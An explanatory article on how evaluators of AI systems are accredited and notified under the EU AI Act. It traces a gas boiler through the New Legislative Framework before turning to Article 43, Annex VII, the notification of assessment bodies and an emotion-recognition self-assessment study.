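# Accrediting AI evaluators: who may certify that an AI system meets the rules, and who checks them

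## What does it mean to accredit an evaluator?

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. Laboratories test, inspectors examine, and certifiers review evidence and issue certificates. It mostly concerns things like lifts, toys and boilers, but lawmakers have now extended it to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires providers (roughly, companies that develop an AI system and sell it under their own name) to put "high-risk" systems through a conformity assessment before sale. For some of those systems, an outside body must take part.

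The value of such an assessment depends on who carries it out. Accreditation is the usual way to check the assessor. A separate organisation, the accreditation body, examines the laboratory or certifier and formally confirms that it is competent and impartial for a stated task. As of December 2026, much of Europe's system for AI is law but not yet in operation, so it is easier to see how accreditation works by following a gas boiler through a system that has run for years.

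### Who checks the boiler, and who checks the checker

The chain starts with a requirement, such as a minimum efficiency for new boilers. Somebody then has to check whether a boiler meets it. The manufacturer can test the boiler in its own laboratory and declare the result, which is called self-assessment. A customer can also check, as when a housing company sends an engineer to the factory before ordering 500 boilers. Or the check can be done by a third party, a body that neither makes the boiler nor wants to buy one. Self-assessment is cheap, and the manufacturer knows the boiler best, but it also wants to sell it. A customer has good reason to be strict, but normally keeps its findings to itself. A third party's result is the one that strangers can use, though the manufacturer usually picks and pays the third party.

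The accreditation body then checks whether the third party can measure a boiler. Its assessors read the procedures, look at the equipment and the staff's qualifications, and watch the work. If satisfied, they grant accreditation for a written scope and come back at intervals. The accreditation covers only that scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure boiler efficiency has not shown that it can test software.

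Each EU member state has one national accreditation body, and these bodies belong to an association called European Accreditation. Its *Relations with European Commission* explains that the bodies are non-profit, act as public authorities and do not compete with one another, and that assessors apply to the one in their own country. Without the ban on competition, an assessor could shop around for the most lenient accreditor. European Accreditation calls accreditation "the last level of control".

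National accreditation bodies check each other. EU law requires this peer evaluation, which tests whether a body meets the common standard. According to European Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026), 44 of the association's 47 members have signed its agreement to recognise each other's accreditations. The association scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026 and had finished 12 by the end of June: six re-evaluations, five extensions to the new field of biobanking, and one "extraordinary" evaluation, of Montenegro's body. Ten bodies gained or kept recognition in at least one field in the same half-year. The report gives outcomes but no findings, so an outsider cannot tell from it how thorough the evaluations were.

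There is one more level above this, and it changed in 2026. Older certificates, contracts and laws refer to two international organisations that ran recognition arrangements: ILAC, for testing, calibration and inspection, and IAF, for certification. The two decided in October 2019 to merge, according to Spain's accreditation body, ENAC, and their successor admitted its first 156 accreditation bodies in 2025. It took over on 1 January 2026 as Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, with a single recognition arrangement. It has used the short form Global ACI since April and now has members from 142 countries, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS. Little changes for certificate holders. According to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation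 organisations* (2026), existing accreditations will still be recognised, and the ILAC and IAF marks remain valid during the transition.

Global ACI evaluates the regional associations, and had scheduled Europe's re-evaluation for the second half of 2026. No higher body evaluates Global ACI. Its core members are accreditation bodies that have agreed to trust each other's work, so oversight at the top depends on peers. Those peers have reason to object to a lax accreditor in one country, because it devalues everyone else's certificates. But they are much better at catching a member that departs from common practice than at noticing when the practice itself is wrong.

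### Laboratories, inspectors and certifiers

A test measures something by a set method, such as how much of its fuel a boiler turns into useful heat at full load. An inspection examines an item or an activity and relies more on the inspector's professional judgement. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026*, a guide from Australia's accreditation body, lists materials, installations, work procedures and services among the things inspected, and cybersecurity among the sectors. Certification is a decision that something conforms, based on test reports, inspection findings and documents. The certifier then issues a certificate in its own name.

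Each job requires different skills, so the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish a separate standard for each kind of body. Accreditors assess each body against the standard for its kind.

| Standard | Whom it governs | What that body would do around a boiler |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure its efficiency and emissions |
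| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine an installed boiler and judge whether it is safe |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Certify that the model meets the rules |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Certify the factory's quality procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify persons | Certify the heating engineer |
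| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Accredit all of the bodies above |

Two of the six are new editions. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* reports that the 2026 version of ISO/IEC 17020 cuts the categories of independence for inspection bodies from three to two, and that ISO/IEC 17024 now has requirements on AI. The AI requirements apply to certifiers that use AI to certify people and don't cover the certification of people who assess AI.

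Readers of certificates most often confuse ISO/IEC 17065, which covers product certification, with ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of management systems. A management-system certificate describes an organisation's procedures, such as how it controls design changes, trains staff and handles complaints, rather than its products. A boiler factory can follow excellent procedures and still sell a boiler that misses the efficiency limit because an engineer entered the wrong target at the start. Similarly, a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, describes how a company runs its AI work but not how any particular model behaves.

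Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a body accredited only to ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks the competence to assess technical systems, while an inspection body lacks the competence to assess a quality management system. All four work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. Some EU product laws let a body approve a manufacturer's quality system instead of examining each product. For several of those procedures, European accreditors use ISO/IEC 17021-1 but also require auditors to know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it.

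### The EU's product law: modules, CE marking and notification

The European system is based on two texts from 2008. Regulation 765/2008 sets the rules for accreditation. Decision 768/2008 is a template from which lawmakers copy definitions, duties and assessment procedures into each new product law. They form the core of the New Legislative Framework. The AI Act is one of some 30 EU acts that follow this framework, by the European Commission's count (2025).

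The template's procedures come in eight "modules", lettered A to H, some with variants. Under Module A the manufacturer does everything itself. The EU's new packaging regulation uses only this module, according to European Accreditation's *Directory of European legislations and EU schemes* (2025). Under Module B an outside body examines only the design, usually on a specimen, so the law has to pair it with a module for the production phase. The least demanding of these is Module C, in which the manufacturer declares that its products match the approved specimen. Under Modules D and E the outside body audits the quality system for production or final testing, and under Module F it verifies the finished products. Module G is for one-off items, each of which the outside body examines. Under Module H the body approves and monitors a quality system that runs from design to final testing, and a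 variant, H1, adds an examination of the design.

The modules are not lettered in order of strictness. Module H involves a lot of outside auditing, but the auditor may never test the product, while under Modules B and C an outside body studies a specimen closely and may never look at how the company is run.

Accreditation does not by itself prove that an assessor is independent of the company whose product it assesses. The European Parliament's research service notes that the 2008 Decision has rules for in-house assessment bodies as well as third parties, and that some module variants let an accredited in-house body do the checking (EPRS, 2026).

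At the end of the procedure the manufacturer applies the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the EU laws that require it, though shoppers tend to take it for an authority's seal of approval. Under Module A, no outsider has to see the product. Jacobs and colleagues warn that even after an outside assessment, one often cannot conclude that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement, and the marking is no defence against a liability claim.

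Where a law does call for an outside body, that body must be notified as well as competent. A national "notifying authority" designates it for a particular law and reports it to the Commission, which lists it in a public database called NANDO. It is then a "notified body", and its certificates count under that law across the Union. Accreditation proves a body's competence, but only notification gives it this legal power. Many accredited laboratories never seek notification because their customers only want trustworthy measurements. Under EU law, accreditation is the preferred evidence for notification but is not always required. European Accreditation's directory lists accreditation under the AI Act as voluntary, with a note that a member state may still make it compulsory.

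Under this arrangement, two notified bodies with identical powers can be assessed against different standards, for instance if one country accredits its boiler certifiers as inspection bodies and its neighbour accredits them as product certifiers. European Accreditation (2025) therefore names a preferred standard for each law and module, including the AI Act. Governments are not bound by this preference, but accreditation bodies must follow it unless a national authority has published different requirements, because it is part of a mandatory document. The association revised that document in June 2026, and accreditation bodies have a year to implement the changes (European Accreditation, *Publication of the revised EA-2/17 EA Document on Accreditation for Notification Purposes*).

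The 2008 framework is due for revision, with the Commission citing "the inadequate practices of notified bodies" as one reason. The European Commission (2026) expected a proposal in the third quarter of 2026. On 5 October 2026, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's large testing companies, still described the reform as upcoming. European Accreditation defends the current system of one non-profit accreditor per country with mandatory peer evaluation.

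### The boiler's whole route

Suppose an Italian company designs a new gas boiler. The boiler must comply with several EU laws, including a regulation on gas appliances and a 1992 directive on hot-water boilers. To comply with the directive, the company's engineers measure the boiler's efficiency and write the technical documentation. The company then hires a notified body, which examines a specimen under Module B and, if it passes, issues a certificate for that type. For series production, the company can use Module C and declare that each boiler matches the type.

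In the 2008 template, Module C needs no outside body. The boiler directive is older than the template and differs from it. European Accreditation (2026) lists the directive's Module C among the procedures that give a notified body work with no direct equivalent in the 2008 text. For that work, the body must be accredited as a product certifier under ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation as a laboratory or as a certifier of management systems is not acceptable, because the body must decide whether the boilers conform, and those accreditations show only that it can take measurements or audit procedures.

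If the notified body is also Italian, it gets its accreditation from Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body, and its legal power from the Italian government. Accredia was listed for a peer re-evaluation in the second half of 2026, when Global ACI was also due to re-evaluate the European association. The CE marking is the only part of this system that the boiler's buyer sees.

### Why AI strains the model

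This process works well for boilers because each one off the production line is nearly identical to the one tested, gas burns the same way from one city to another, and engineers long ago agreed on how to measure efficiency. All three conditions are less certain for AI systems.

Providers update software after it has been assessed, and some systems keep learning in use. The AI Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", but this helps only when somebody notices that a change was substantial. Jacobs and colleagues describe a slower kind of change, in which a system's outputs feed back into its own data and make it more biased over the years without anyone having modified it. They conclude that a one-time examination of a continuously learning or black-box system is inconclusive, and that the assessor has to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, then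 keep monitoring the system in use. Their argument holds even though they work for an accreditation body and might be expected to favour more assessment, because examining one version of a system provides evidence about later versions only if they are the same.

AI systems are also hard to assess before they are sold because the assessor sees little of the context in which they will be used. A diagnostic tool that does well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's, and whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on who applies and what the employer does with the scores.

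The methods for testing AI are also new. In December 2024 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published *CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024*, a technical report that reviews current methods and practices for assessing the conformity of AI. The review is useful groundwork, but it is not a method that an accreditor could check a laboratory against. Accreditors are good at checking whether a laboratory follows an agreed method correctly, for example by having several laboratories measure the same item and comparing the results. Where no agreed method exists, they can still check for impartiality, record-keeping and qualified staff, but they cannot confirm that the test measures the right thing. Peer evaluation will not fill that gap, because the peers lack an agreed method too.

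## Which AI systems must an outside body assess before sale in the EU?

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act lets providers assess most kinds of high-risk AI system themselves, much as Module A does. It requires an outside body to take part in assessing some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in certain products, such as lifts and medical devices, whose own laws already require one.

No provider has had to follow Article 43 yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.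 They did not postpone Article 43, which is in another part of the Act, but assessors have no binding requirements to check until those dates.

### What counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice. A provider can still conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then write down its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning, but no outside body checks it before sale.

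An AI system is also high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the law covering that product must require a third-party assessment. The 2026 amendments narrowed the first condition. AI that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

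The second condition leaves a gap for custom-made medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most of these need no third-party assessment, even in classes where a mass-produced device would. AI in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the product route, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the 2026 amendments did not make one.

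### The decision path

| System | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric system, with standards applied in full | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Any other biometric system | Annex VII | A notified body, or a public authority for police, immigration, asylum and EU bodies |
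| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I | The product law's own procedure | Whoever that law names |

If a system falls under both Annex III and Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the product law.

Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system in three steps, which Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out. First, it verifies that its quality management system (its documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring) complies with the Act. Second, it examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Third, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. According to the guide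 *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, the provider must then sign a declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years, apply the CE marking and, in most cases, register the system in an EU database.

Biometric systems here are those that identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their bodily features, or recognise emotions. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Common specifications serve the same purpose, and the Commission can adopt them itself where standards are lacking. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess the system. Where the EU has cited a standard with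 a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

The rule's effect therefore depends on whether the standards are ready. If none is in place on 2 December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body. Once a full set exists, they could all do without one. The risk to the public would be the same in both cases, so outside assessment serves more to make up for missing standards than to guard against dangerous systems.

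Normally the provider chooses its notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions. For these systems, the market surveillance authority, the regulator that oversees products already on sale, acts as the notified body. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor. This keeps sensitive police systems away from commercial certifiers, but the same authority that approves a system must later decide whether it was wrong to do so. The exception applies only when the provider uses Annex VII, so a company selling face recognition to the police could still assess itself if it had applied the standards in full.

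Many systems will be exempt from these requirements because they were on sale first. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Other systems have no such deadline, which gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

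### AI inside regulated products

The comparison of old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* shows that lawmakers rewrote the paragraph on products but did not change the rules for Annex III. The principle for products is unchanged. A lift maker, for example, follows lift law, and the AI Act's requirements are included in that assessment, so the company doesn't need a second procedure.

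Jacobs and colleagues found a serious weakness in the original version. A notified body could have examined a learning system once and never asked how the company handles changes to it, because most product laws assign their procedures without regard to AI and several allow Module B with Module C. The Commission's proposal for the amendments added the audit but deleted the clauses on technical documentation and testing, so under Module H a body could have audited the company without examining the AI.

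The final text, as published on EUR-Lex, requires both. It also adds assessment and continued surveillance of the quality management system, and keeps the notified body's powers to see data, demand tests and inspect the model. Bodies already notified under a product law can do this work at first if an authority has checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

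Some product laws, such as those for toys and some watercraft, let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards. Manufacturers worried that adding AI would remove this option. The amendments confirm that they keep it if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, a toy maker with high-risk AI in its product appears to need a notified body. The same paragraph also says that no manufacturer has to choose third-party assessment "only because" its product contains a high-risk AI safety component. A manufacturer could try to rely on that sentence, but the condition is more specific and probably prevails. No authority has yet had to apply either provision.

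The amendments moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered vehicles and aircraft. The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to Section B products and have to be written into each product's own law. The Commission must add them to the EU's Machinery Regulation in time to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Some machinery will still need outside assessment. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Machinery Regulation already requires a third party where a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It does not automatically require one for other AI safety functions.

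In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, as part of a wider revision of the two medical device regulations. The July 2026 amendments did not move them and cite both regulations as examples of Section A law. A diagnostic tool that needs a notified body under medical device law will therefore need the combined assessment from August 2028, unless lawmakers adopt the revision first.

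The Commission can also limit an AI Act duty for Section A products where a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Its decision will partly determine how much a notified body has to check in a medical device or a lift.

### What the notified body does

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the full procedure, which resembles Module H1 and covers both the company and the system.

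The provider applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. This prevents the provider from seeking several assessments and choosing the most favourable. The application lists every AI system under the same quality management system and includes the technical documentation for each. The notified body first decides whether the quality management system meets the Act and gives reasons for its decision.

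It then examines the technical documentation of the system itself. Where relevant, the provider must give the body full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary, but only as far as the body's task requires. The body can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests of its own.

The body can access the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers set by training), only if it submits a reasoned request and shows that it has exhausted all other reasonable means of assessment and that they were not enough. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

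This order of steps protects the provider's secrets but weakens the assessment somewhat. Under Annex VII, a body that finds the provider's test report convincing never has to run the system, whereas a laboratory testing a boiler starts by lighting it. The quality of the assessment therefore depends heavily on whether the body's staff can tell a sound report from one that is only well presented.

If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which states any conditions on its validity. Under Article 44 of the Act, the certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

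After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the company periodically, may visit the places where it designs and tests its systems, and may run more tests on certified systems. The provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the system needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance and the first assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications. This is sensible, since such a system would otherwise constantly need new certificates, but it also gives providers an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as the notified body will accept.

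### When the AI Office is responsible

The amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots, sole charge of enforcement for two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category excludes AI related to Annex I products and several sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

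The new Article 75(1e) also makes the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment these systems need before sale. This will mainly affect biometric systems, because Article 43 requires an outside body only for biometrics and products, and most product AI is exempt. One example is an emotion-recognition service that a chatbot developer builds on its own model.

A notified body, rather than the AI Office, may do the testing. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but because the Commission assigns the work, a body that wants more of it has less reason to please the provider than under the ordinary procedure.

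### An emotion-recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports a voluntary self-assessment of the AI system in RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the emotion the system detects in the viewer's face through a webcam. The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt it. They then assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. Of the catalogue's six dimensions of trustworthy AI, they assessed reliability and fairness, and left out other dimensions of similar risk for lack of time.

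The rebuilt system sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so judged by accuracy alone it worked moderately well. Technical tests then showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability across the four emotions, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39. Even when it was right, it rated the four emotions as almost equally likely, which could not be seen from the reported accuracy. The training data had no labels for age, sex or race, which made it impossible to check for fairness.

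The researchers enlarged the model from about 1,700 adjustable values to more than 300,000, added photographs and used another program to estimate the missing labels. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum in their assessment, and confidence rose to 79%. The accuracy figures before and after the changes come from different sets of images, so part of the gain may reflect the new test. The higher confidence may not be an improvement either. If the 79% is an average over all answers, the system's confidence now exceeds its accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

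In the fairness assessment, accuracy was 70% for women and 66% for men. It was nearly 70% for people labelled Caucasian and 62% for those labelled African-American, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. It was 46% for people over 70. The researchers could not find more training images of older people, and noted that the elderly were not the installation's main audience. They called the low accuracy a known limitation that would have to be resolved for any other use, and concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness criteria.

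Autischer and colleagues make clear that none of this was a legal conformity assessment. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so meeting it gives no presumption of conformity. A provider would also have needed a compliant quality management system, full technical documentation, a plan for monitoring after sale and a declaration of conformity.

They may not have been allowed to assess the system themselves. Suppose a company wanted to sell it to cinemas in January 2028. The company would first have to confirm that the use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition is in the biometric part of Annex III, so without harmonised standards or common specifications, the company would need a notified body to assess the system. That body could demand further tests on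 older faces. If it found that the training data fell short of the Act's requirements, it would have to refuse the certificate, and the company would have to retrain the system before applying again. If the buyer were a border agency, a public authority would do the assessment.

### The case for and against self-assessment

Lawmakers had a practical reason to let providers assess their own systems. If every hiring tool and exam-marking system needed a certificate before sale, new notified bodies would face a backlog from the start, delaying useful products as well as dangerous ones. Under Article 43, the Commission may extend the Annex VII procedure to the other areas of Annex III, but it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

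Providers can also act at once on what they find. In the emotion-recognition study, the researchers found faults that the original documentation had missed and fixed most of them, because they were assessing and rebuilding at the same time. A notified body can refuse a certificate, but it can't redesign the product, and consulting for the provider would compromise its independence.

The same study shows the weakness of self-assessment. The people who built the system also decided which failures mattered, and they passed it on fairness even though its success rate was below half for one age group. They had a defensible reason and nothing to sell, and they published the figure. A company with a launch date would be under far more pressure to find such a reason, and the figure would stay in documentation that an authority sees only if it asks. Developers can easily pass a system in good faith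 despite such a failure, though one study of an art installation can't show how often they would.

Jacobs and colleagues also object that internal control requires only one assessment of the quality management system and of the plan for monitoring the product after sale. Annex VI does not require periodic audits, as Annex VII does, so no outside assessor checks whether the company keeps to its procedures. This matters most for systems that drift in use. The provider must still monitor its product, and regulators can investigate, but a rejected job applicant is unlikely to know that a hiring tool has become biased, let alone prove it.

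Outside assessment also has problems, because the provider usually pays for it and it would be hard to do well before standards exist. Internal control is therefore reasonable as a temporary measure. It is much harder to defend as a permanent arrangement for systems that help decide who gets a job or a university place, because the people harmed by a lenient assessment have no part in it. The Commission could choose an option between the present rule and full certification, since it can apply "parts" of Annex VII to these systems without a new law. For example, it could add periodic audits for hiring tools while leaving the first assessment to the provider.

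## How does a body become a notified body for AI?

A conformity assessment body becomes a notified body for AI once a national authority has checked it against Article 31 of the AI Act and reported it to the Commission and the other member states, and none of them has objected in time. Articles 28 to 39 set out the procedure. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A body could therefore in principle have held the status for over a year, but most countries missed the deadline, also 2 August 2025, for naming the authorities that the Act requires.

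A German certifier that is already a notified body for medical devices might want to assess software that looks for tumours in X-ray images and a webcam system that recognises emotions. The Act covers the X-ray software as a product and the webcam system as biometrics.

### Application, assessment and notification

The certifier applies in the country where it is established, so it can't pick the most lenient authority in Europe. Its application describes the assessments it wants to do, the modules it would follow and the types of AI system for which it claims competence, and includes an accreditation certificate if it has one. Under Article 29 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024), a certifier without a certificate must supply all the documents the authority needs to verify its compliance with Article 31 and monitor it regularly afterwards.

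Article 28 lets a member state have its national accreditation body assess applicants and later monitor them. The people in the notifying authority who decide on a notification must be different from those who assessed the applicant, and the authority may not sell assessments or consultancy. It also needs staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, so each government has to recruit AI experts before it can approve any outside assessor.

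If the certifier passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through the Commission's electronic tool. They then have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it rests on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the countries involved and the applicant, and decides whether the authorisation is justified. Two weeks is hardly long enough to judge whether a body can test a neural network, so the short period makes sense only if the accreditor has done its work well.

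The certifier might have to wait two months for the X-ray software, because notified bodies don't demonstrate their competence through accreditation under the medical device laws, so it may have no accreditation certificate. For the webcam system, an accreditation would shorten the wait to two weeks.

### What Article 31 demands of the organisation

A notified body must be a legal entity under the law of a member state. It must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent anyone who does. They also may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. However, the Act allows the body to use an AI system that it needs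 for its own operations, even one it has assessed.

Confidentiality matters more for AI systems than for products such as boilers, because Annex VII can give the notified body access to training data and, as a last resort, to the trained model. The body needs documented procedures that bind its staff, committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors to secrecy. They may disclose what they learn only to the notifying authorities or where the law requires it.

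The body must also meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements" and, unless a state assumes the liability, take out "appropriate" liability insurance. The article does not define the cybersecurity requirements or set a minimum sum for the insurance. National authorities will have to decide what "suitable" and "appropriate" mean, and they could easily decide differently. A certifier that stores thousands of patients' X-rays would be an attractive target for hackers, so the cybersecurity clause should be more specific.

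Most of these demands come from the 2008 template for product laws. The cybersecurity clause and the requirement for permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI are additions. Under Article 32, a body that meets the harmonised standards for assessors is presumed to satisfy Article 31, as far as those standards cover its requirements.

### The codes that define what a body may assess

Notification always covers a stated scope. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 added Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes that applicants must use to describe that scope. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to AI technologies.

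| Group | Codes |
|---|---|
| Product laws (AIP) | 0102 toys; 0103 recreational craft; 0104 lifts; 0105 equipment for explosive atmospheres; 0106 radio equipment; 0107 pressure equipment; 0108 cableways; 0109 personal protective equipment; 0110 gas appliances; 0111 medical devices; 0112 in vitro diagnostics |
| Biometrics (AIB) | 0201 remote identification; 0202 categorisation; 0203 emotion recognition |
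| Technologies (AIH) | 0101 symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation; 0201 structured data; 0202 signals and audio; 0203 text; 0204 images and video; 0205 systems that learn from their environment; 0301 generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models; 0401 other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The product codes follow the numbering of Section A of Annex I. They start at 0102 because machinery, formerly the first entry, has moved to Section B.

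The German certifier would request these codes:

- **AIP 0111**, for AI covered by the medical devices regulation
- **AIB 0203**, for emotion recognition systems
- **AIH 0204**, for systems that process images and video, which both of its intended products do

If the X-ray software also uses laboratory values, the certifier needs code AIH 0201 as well. The certifier needs AIH 0301 if the software uses a language model to draft the radiologist's report, because the codes for images, text and other data exclude generative AI.

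The entry for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, is badly drafted. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI", but many agents run on general-purpose models, and AIH 0301 already covers systems based on those models. A careful applicant would therefore request both codes. The Commission can amend the list without a new law, and this entry would be a good one to correct first.

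AIH 0301 is also very broad. It covers both systems that write text and systems that generate synthetic scans, although testing them takes different skills. The product code narrows the field somewhat, but the authority will still have to ask which kinds of generative AI the applicant can assess.

### Which accreditation counts

An authority that relies on accreditation has to know which accreditation standard suits the body's task. *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026), a report that European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) updated in May, treats the Annex VII procedure as equivalent to Module H1, in which a notified body both audits the quality system and examines the design. EA prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, the European edition of the standard for product certifiers, for this procedure because examining technical documentation is product certification. For plain Module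 H, in which the body only audits the quality system, EA prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1.

The association settled on its preferences for the various product laws after some argument. Some commenters favoured the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, for many modules, and some objected that ISO/IEC 17065 doesn't cover testing. The project team replied that under clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier must meet the relevant requirements of the laboratory standard when it tests. This matters for AI because Annex VII requires a body to run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests.

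Still, the report is less demanding about AI than about cybersecurity. For type examination under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, it lists ISO/IEC 17065 and adds that "testing and inspection capability will be required". Its entry for the AI Act has no such line, so national accreditors have more room to decide how much testing an AI certifier must be able to do. They also have not yet agreed which clauses of the management-system standard apply when they use ISO/IEC 17065 for Module H1.

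CEN-CENELEC's technical report of December 2024, TR 17894, also leads to ISO/IEC 17065, but it matches the modules slightly differently. It compares internal control with Module A, the review of documents and quality system with Module H1, the body's access to source code and data with Module B, and the body's own tests with Module D. The comparison with Module D is weak, since the report's own table describes a notified body under that module as assessing the quality system. This makes little practical difference, because European Accreditation prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for Modules B and D too.

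The two documents differ more in how binding they are. TR 17894 is a non-binding review based on the text of the Act as it stood in February 2024. European Accreditation puts its choices into EA-2/17, which is mandatory. According to Accredia's *Notified bodies*, the June 2026 revision of EA-2/17 added a chapter on subcontracting and a supplement, for information only, with examples of how to define an accreditation's scope. The transition runs until 25 June 2027, so some of the first AI applicants could face the old rules in one country and the new ones in another.

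### Shortcuts for bodies that already assess products

The 2026 amendments make clear that a body already notified for lifts or medical devices needs a separate designation under the AI Act, which was uncertain when TR 17894 came out. The amendments also offer such bodies some help.

A body can make a single application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law also provides for a single application. The authority that handles the product law normally runs the procedure and must avoid repeating checks. Two other simplifications don't depend on the product law. A body that holds designations under several product laws applies only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers all of them. It can also use documents and certificates from its earlier designations to support and speed up the new one.

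The amendments also give existing product bodies an interim power to assess AI in their products before they are designated under the Act. They may use it only if an authority has already checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31 as part of their existing notification. Those paragraphs require a body to be independent of the provider, to take no part in development or conflicting consultancy, to act with professional integrity and competence, and to have staff who know the relevant AI.

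The last of these conditions could exclude many bodies. An authority that approved a lift inspector ten years ago had no reason to ask whether the inspector's staff understood machine learning. A strict reading limits the interim power to bodies whose existing notification includes a check of AI knowledge. A lenient authority might instead accept a general check of technical competence, which would let in bodies that know little about AI. The condition leaves out Article 31's paragraphs on confidentiality, insurance and cybersecurity. Product laws generally have their own rules on confidentiality and insurance, so the main gap is cybersecurity.

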